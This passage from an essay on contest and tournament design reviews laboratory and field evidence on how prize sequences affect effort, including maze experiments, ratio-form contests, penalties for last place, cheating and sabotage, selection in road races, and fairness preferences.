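The same prize sequence can therefore have two different justifications. In Dietzenbacher and Kondratev's laboratory example, the best of five researchers gets $4,000 and the others get $1,000 each, which the head of the laboratory considers a fair bonus. In the status model, the losers' payment is the least that will keep them in the contest. If $500 were enough to keep them in, an organiser who wanted effort would cut the losers' bonuses to $500 each and give the winner $6,000. The head of the laboratory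 would have no reason to do so if $1,000 still seemed fair.

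## What experiments and real competitions show

In a laboratory, researchers can divide the same budget in several ways and randomly assign people to each. Organisers of real competitions rarely do this, so most of the direct evidence on prize sequences comes from experiments with students. In some experiments, participants do a real task, such as solving mazes. In others, they choose a number that represents effort and pay for it with money the researchers give them. Choosing numbers lets researchers set the exact costs a model assumes, but it leaves out the boredom or enjoyment of real work.

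### Do people try under equal division?

The models predict that self-interested contestants make no effort when every rank pays the same. Freeman and Gelber (2010), in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, tested this with 468 people in groups of six. Everyone first spent 15 minutes solving mazes on paper, at 20 cents per maze, to measure their skill. In a second 15-minute round, each group had $30 in prizes. In some groups everyone received $5, in others the top scorer received all $30, and in the rest the prizes by rank were $15, $7, $5, $2, $1 and nothing. Half the groups learned all their members' first-round scores before the second round.

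The average number of mazes solved in the second round was:

| | Equal division | Graduated prizes | Winner-takes-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round scores known | 15.6 | 18.6 | 16.1 |
| First-round scores unknown | 12.9 | 16.4 | 16.5 |

The zero-effort prediction was clearly wrong here. People under equal division solved about four fifths as many mazes as people competing for graduated prizes. They also solved at least as many as in the first round, when they were paid for each maze, though practice may explain some of that. But the experiment was a fairly weak test, because participants had already agreed to spend the time in the laboratory and had little else to do there. People might make much less effort for equal pay over months of dull work.

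Some of the effort seems to come from caring about rank. Under equal division, people who knew the first-round scores solved 2.7 more mazes than people who didn't, although neither group earned anything for extra mazes. The difference was larger for men than for women. Freeman and Gelber suggest that people who found they had done badly may have tried harder out of competitiveness.

Recognition can have a similar effect outside the laboratory. For *Getting More Work for Nothing?* (2010), Kosfeld and Neckermann hired students to work on a database for an international charity and offered some of them a congratulatory card for the best performance. The card had no monetary value, but students who could win it performed about 12 per cent better on average. This fits Brown's suggestion that a competition can reserve its title for the winner and still share out the money. The experiment doesn't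 show how much effort a title would motivate if large cash prizes were also at stake.

In *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019) found that most workers stayed past the minimum time even without explicit financial incentives, but that a tournament prize raised working time and effort by more than 80 per cent. Their experiment compares having a prize with having none, so it provides little evidence about how to divide one.

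### One prize or several when abilities differ

In the maze experiment, when contestants knew the first-round scores, graduated prizes beat winner-takes-all by 1.8 mazes after allowing for those scores. If the two prize sequences were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. When contestants didn't know the scores, the advantage was only 0.2 mazes.

An earlier version of the paper, Freeman and Gelber's *Optimal Inequality/Optimal Incentives*, says that output follows an inverted U, rising with prize inequality and then falling. The rise is well supported, but the evidence for the fall is mostly that uncertain difference of 1.8 mazes. The experiment also used only three prize sequences, which is too few to show where output peaks.

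The results are more informative when we separate the stronger contestants from the weaker ones. From Freeman and Gelber's regressions, we can calculate how many more mazes people solved in the second round than in the first:

| | Equal division | Graduated prizes | Winner-takes-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, scores known | 3.34 | 5.79 | 6.05 |
| Bottom half, scores known | 2.41 | 6.63 | 2.29 |
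| Top half, scores unknown | −0.27 | 5.43 | 5.08 |
| Bottom half, scores unknown | 1.32 | 3.30 | 3.27 |

Weaker contestants who knew how they compared with the others improved no more under winner-takes-all than under equal division. They improved by over four mazes more under graduated prizes, which gave them something they could realistically win. The models predict that winner-takes-all will discourage weaker contestants in this way when a favourite is far ahead.

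The models also predict that lower prizes make the strongest contestants try less hard, but the maze experiment shows almost no sign of this. Both the top half and the person with the best first-round score in each group improved by about the same amount under the two sequences. Perhaps good solvers were already working about as fast as they could.

These results support several prizes when contestants know their rivals, but they test Moldovanu and Sela's model less directly, because contestants in that model know only their own ability. In the groups that didn't learn the scores, which come closest to the model, the two sequences tied. Moldovanu and Sela predict an advantage for several prizes only if costs are convex enough, and nobody knows how convex the cost of solving mazes is.

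Müller and Schotter's *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations* (2010) tests the theory of optimal prizes more directly. On average, people behaved as the theory predicts, but their effort did not rise smoothly with ability as it should have. Low-ability contestants dropped out, making little or no effort, and high-ability ones tried too hard.

Müller and Schotter attribute the split to loss aversion. Someone who is likely to lose can avoid disappointment by not trying. Similarly, strongly loss-averse people sometimes stay out of the contest in Ryvkin and Wu's model. If Müller and Schotter are right, winner-takes-all may discourage weaker contestants more than models that assume risk-neutral contestants predict.

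However, weaker contestants don't always give up. Lim, Chen and Ham (2011) ran three-person tournaments between favourites and underdogs, varied the prizes and announced the results publicly. Both groups tried harder than the theory predicted. People may be less willing to give up when others will see their results.

### One prize or several between equals

Sheremeta (2009), in *Contest Design*, compared prize sequences in ratio-form contests with r = 1, where a person's chance of winning is their share of total effort. Students with equal costs competed in groups of four for a budget of 120 francs (the experiment's currency), and each had 60 francs to spend in every round. Forty-eight students played winner-takes-all and a three-to-one split, which Sheremeta took from Galton. Another 48 played for two equal prizes and in a pair of separate two-person contests. Each student played 30 rounds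 of each of their two formats.

| Prizes | Predicted effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| 90 and 30 | 20.0 | 29.3 |
| 60 and 60 | 17.5 | 21.6 |
| 60 in each of two separate contests | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The effort each prize split drew followed the order the theory predicts. Two equal prizes drew 28 per cent less effort than a single prize, compared with a predicted 22 per cent. Galton's split drew only 2 per cent less, and that difference was statistically significant only in the last 15 rounds. An organiser may therefore lose very little effort by giving a quarter of the money to the runner-up.

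The amounts of effort are harder to trust. Someone who chose at random between 0 and 60 francs would spend 30 on average, and Sheremeta couldn't rule out random choice for either winner-takes-all or Galton's split. When another 12 students had only 40 francs to spend, average effort fell to 21.6 under winner-takes-all and 21.0 under Galton's split. In theory the lower limit should have made no difference, since 40 francs was still far more than the equilibrium effort.

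Sheremeta explains this using quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose better options but make mistakes, particularly when a mistake reduces their payoff only slightly. If the best choice is about 22 and the maximum is 60, there is much more room to spend too much than too little. With a maximum of 40, overspending and underspending roughly cancel out.

The mistakes weren't purely random, because students who spent a lot under one prize sequence also tended to spend a lot under the other. Some never spent anything, while others averaged about 50. Students chose the extremes of 0 and 60 more often under winner-takes-all than under Galton's split. So two organisers could get almost the same average effort from very different groups of people.

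Results from all-pay experiments are more favourable to sharing. *And the first runner-up is* cites two, by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2003) and by Müller and Schotter, in which several prizes drew more effort than one. Convex costs in the all-pay experiments, if they were used, would explain the difference, since Sheremeta used linear costs. But Harbring and Irlenbusch also set a maximum effort, which limits how hard people can compete for a single prize.

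### Rewarding first place or penalising last place

In a noisy tournament, an organiser can motivate people with a bonus for first place or a penalty for last. Dutcher, Balafoutas and colleagues (*Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last*, 2015) compared the two in groups of three and six people, who chose their effort and faced convex costs. They set the prizes so that predicted effort and average pay were the same in every case.

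To see how this works, suppose three equally able people compete for an average prize of 50, and luck is symmetric. The prizes could be:

| Incentive | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for first place | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Penalty for last place | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Both | 65 | 50 | 35 |

With three people and symmetric luck, effort should depend only on the difference between the first and last prizes, which is 30 in each row. But Dutcher and colleagues found that a penalty for last place drew more effort than a bonus for first place. Combining the two drew the most effort, especially in groups of six. In groups of three, the penalty alone did almost as well as the combination, probably because each person had a one in three chance of coming last.

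The bonus for first place led many people to choose very low effort. The penalty almost eliminated those low efforts but also discouraged very high ones. With both incentives, people had a reason to avoid the bottom, and some still competed hard for the top. Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts that the bonus alone draws the least effort, but it does not predict that the combination draws the most.

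People didn't simply need more practice with the bonus either. Their choices moved further from the best response as the experiment went on.

This doesn't show that loser-gets-nothing is better than winner-takes-all for an organiser with a fixed budget. In the example above, the organiser pays every rank at least 30. If the last prize could be zero, a budget of 150 would allow prizes of 150, 0 and 0, or of 75, 75 and 0. The gap between the top and bottom prizes is twice as large in the first sequence. Loser-gets-nothing would draw more effort only if people's dislike of coming last made up for that difference.

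Earlier experiments varied the number of equal prizes. *Multiperson Tournaments*, by Orrison, Schotter and Weigelt, compares several tournament designs in the laboratory. According to Dutcher and colleagues, this experiment and one by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008) both found that effort was highest when there were as many winners as losers. Dutcher and colleagues also point out that these experiments didn't hold predicted effort and pay per person constant.

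An extra prize can increase effort simply by increasing the budget. Suppose six equally able people compete, luck follows a bell curve and each winner gets 30. The first-order condition for a noisy tournament implies that extra effort is worth 1.67 times as much with three winners as with one, but the prizes cost three times as much. If three winners split a budget of 30 equally, extra effort is worth only 0.56 times as much as under winner-takes-all.

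### Why people try too hard

People in experiments often spend more than the equilibrium predicts. In Sheremeta's winner-takes-all contest, four students together spent an average of 120.1 francs on a prize of 120, so on average they gained nothing by taking part.

*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) studied possible reasons for this with 144 students, who competed in pairs for 100 francs. An effort of e cost e²/100, and performance was effort multiplied by luck. In one contest, the student with the better performance won the whole prize. In another, a lottery gave the whole prize to one student, and each student's chance of winning was their share of the pair's total performance. In the third, the two students divided the prize in proportion to their performances.

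| Contest | Predicted effort, less luck | Average effort, less luck | Predicted effort, more luck | Average effort, more luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance takes all | 70.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Lottery | 34.6 | 51.3 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| Proportional division | 34.6 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 42.4 |

As the theory predicts, people tried hardest when the best performance took the whole prize, and they tried less when luck played a larger part. But they tried much harder than predicted in the other two contests, the lottery and proportional division. The lottery drew more effort of the two, even though a given effort brings the same average payment in both.

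One possible reason is that people enjoy winning. When Cason and colleagues gave each student 100 francs and let them compete for a prize of zero, more than half spent something. Those who spent the most also put about 9 more units of effort into the main contests, though some of them may have misunderstood the task. More risk-averse students tried less hard in all three contests, especially in the lottery.

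An organiser may welcome this extra effort, but it leaves the contestants with less money. In the lottery with less luck, students ended up with an average of 19.7 francs after costs, instead of the predicted 38.0. People who can choose where to compete might stop entering such a contest.

Letting people choose whether to enter can reverse the comparison between sharing and winner-takes-all. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) used an experiment to compare a single prize with one divided in proportion to each contestant's achievement. The proportional prize attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement, mainly because it discouraged weaker people less. In the 2020 experiment, everyone had to take part and had the same costs, so sharing the prize couldn't have this benefit.

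### Cheating and sabotage

Large prize gaps can also encourage people to win in ways that don't help the organiser. Freeman and Gelber's subjects reported their own scores, and some claimed mazes they hadn't solved under the rules. Most of these had left a maze unfinished and counted the ones after it. When first-round scores were known, the average number of false claims per person was 0.18 under equal division, 0.46 under winner-takes-all and 0.51 under graduated prizes.

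Among the stronger half of contestants, false claims were about six times as common under winner-takes-all as under equal division, after allowing for misreporting in the first round. The weaker half, who had little chance of winning the single prize, showed no clear tendency to cheat more for it. Graduated prizes tempted people throughout the ranking to cheat, just as they motivated them to solve mazes. Freeman and Gelber left the false claims out of their totals, so cheating doesn't explain the differences in output.

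People can also improve their rank by making a rival do worse. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which both effort and sabotage rose with the gap between the winner's and loser's pay. Contestants can't harm each other in the models that favour winner-takes-all, so a firm whose employees can withhold help or damage a colleague's work should choose a smaller gap than would be best in those models.

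### Why real competitions are hard to interpret

A road race that puts most of its prize budget into first place can have faster times than one that spreads the same budget over twenty places, even if the large prize didn't make anyone run faster. Suppose fast runners take 30 minutes and slow runners take 34, whatever the prizes. If half the entrants in the first race are fast and only a quarter in the second, the average times are 32 and 33 minutes, though no one has changed their effort.

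Something like this seems to happen in real races. Sheremeta describes a study of American road races by Lynch and Zax (2000), in which performances were better when the differences between prizes were larger. The effect disappeared once Lynch and Zax controlled for the runners' ability, so they concluded that larger differences attract faster runners rather than making each runner faster.

Researchers can't correct for this by assuming that the best contestants always choose the richest contest. In the model in *The Ponds Dilemma*, the share of people entering the contest with larger or more numerous prizes doesn't rise steadily with ability. A contest that rewards ability more reliably can attract a disproportionate number of people with very low ability. To separate effort from selection, researchers need good measures of ability or contestants who didn't choose their contest because of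 its prizes.

The organiser's choices cause a similar problem. A race director who expects one star and many ordinary runners may spread the prize money to keep the others interested, while a director who expects a close race may put more of it into first place. Comparing the two races would then confuse the effect of the prizes with that of the mix of runners.

Golf has detailed records of performance and prize money, but the PGA Tour divides large and small purses in the same proportions. The gap between first and second prize is $355,000 in a $5 million purse and $710,000 in a $10 million purse. Comparing these tournaments could show whether more money improves scores, but not whether a different division of the same money would. Freeman and Gelber note that Ehrenberg and Bognanno's study of golf (1990) found that prizes affect performance but did not examine which distribution draws the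 most effort.

Players within one tournament also face different prize gaps. Someone close to the lead can gain a lot from passing one more player, while someone in tenth place can gain very little. But the leaders may also be more skilled, in better form or under more pressure, so comparing their scores with other players' scores doesn't measure the effect of the gaps alone.

Some field evidence supports discouragement. Cason and colleagues cite Jennifer Brown's 2011 study of superstars as evidence that a highly skilled competitor can make others perform worse. Lakhani, Boudreau and Menietti found in *Performance Responses To Competition Across Skill-Levels In Rank Order Tournaments* that most participants in programming contests did worse when competition increased, while the most skilled did better.

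This resembles the split between dropouts and workaholics in laboratory experiments. It suggests that a contest that discourages most people can still suit an organiser who wants an excellent winning entry, but not one who needs useful work from everyone. However, neither finding shows that a different prize sequence would have kept the weaker contestants trying. Lakhani and colleagues simulate changes in prizes, so their conclusions about prizes depend on the model being right.

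### What do people consider fair?

People's own choices provide some evidence about equality. At the end of their 2020 experiment, Cason and colleagues asked each student to choose between $2 for both themselves and another student and various unequal divisions:

| Unequal alternative | Chose equal amounts | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| $2 for self, $1 for the other | 85% | 15% |
| $3 for self, $1 for the other | 16% | 84% |
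| $2 for self, $4 for the other | 42% | 58% |
| $3 for self, $5 for the other | 15% | 85% |

Most students rejected unequal amounts when the inequality cost the other student a dollar and benefited nobody. But few would give up a dollar of their own to make the amounts equal, whether they were ahead or behind. A large minority chose equal amounts when this cost them nothing but cost the other student $2. They may have valued equality itself or just disliked being behind.

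These choices are only weak evidence about fair prizes. Students who took $3 and left $1 may still have thought that $2 each was fairer, and nobody had earned the money by winning a contest. A better experiment would have spectators, who have no money at stake, divide the earnings of a winner and a loser. The researcher could tell some spectators that skill decided the contest and others that a coin toss did. If spectators gave the winner more only when told that skill decided the contest, this would suggest they care about merit. If they gave the winner more in both cases, they might think that winning itself deserves a reward, or that an organiser should keep a promise.

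Views about fairness could also affect effort. Cason and colleagues report that Eisenkopf and Teyssier (2013) observed more effort in a winner-takes-all lottery than under proportional division, and attributed it to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Someone who hates being behind has an extra reason to compete when the loser gets nothing. But in Cason and colleagues' experiment, students who consistently disliked being behind did not try significantly harder in any of the contests. Enjoyment of winning predicted effort better.

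### Which predictions hold up?

The experiments support some of the theory's advice about prizes, but several of its predictions about behaviour fail:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal division draws no effort | Fails in the maze experiment, though prizes increase effort |
| One prize draws more effort than two equal prizes in a ratio-form contest between equals | Holds |
| People choose the equilibrium effort | Usually fails, and the amount they can spend affects their choice |
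| Effort rises smoothly with ability | Fails, because some weak contestants drop out |
| Several prizes can draw more effort when abilities differ | Some support, mostly from weaker contestants who know their rivals |
| A bonus for first place and an equivalent penalty for last place draw the same effort | Fails, because the penalty draws more |
| Heavy-tailed luck favours sharing the prizes | Not tested in these experiments |
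| Effort changes with λ as the models predict | Not tested in these experiments |

The maze experiment comes closest to testing geometric prizes. Its graduated prizes are very similar to a geometric sequence with λ = 1/2 and the same budget:

| Rank | Maze experiment | Geometric, λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $15.24 |
| 2 | $7 | $7.62 |
| 3 | $5 | $3.81 |
| 4 | $2 | $1.90 |
| 5 | $1 | $0.95 |
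| 6 | $0 | $0.48 |

A nearly geometric sequence of prizes drew about as much effort as winner-takes-all when contestants didn't know the scores, and possibly more when they did. If the six contestants had been equally able, with quadratic costs of effort and normally distributed luck, the first-order condition would have implied 38 per cent less effort under the graduated prizes than under winner-takes-all. Only one value of λ was tested, so we can't tell whether 0.3 or 0.7 would have done better.

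Sheremeta's design would be a simple way to test this. With four contestants and a budget of 120, the predicted effort per contestant is 22.5 under winner-takes-all. It falls to 19.7 with λ = 0.2, which gives prizes of about 96.2, 19.2, 3.8 and 0.8, and to 12.8 with λ = 1/2, which gives prizes of 64, 32, 16 and 8. If people strongly dislike coming last, effort might actually fall less.

Testing Xiao's theorem would require a different experiment, in which contestants have different, known costs and the highest score always wins. In the earlier example with prizes of 4, 2 and 1, the weakest contestant skips a range of scores, and researchers could look for that gap in the data. It may be hard to find, since the students in Sheremeta's contests chose efforts across the whole range even when the theory predicted a single effort level.
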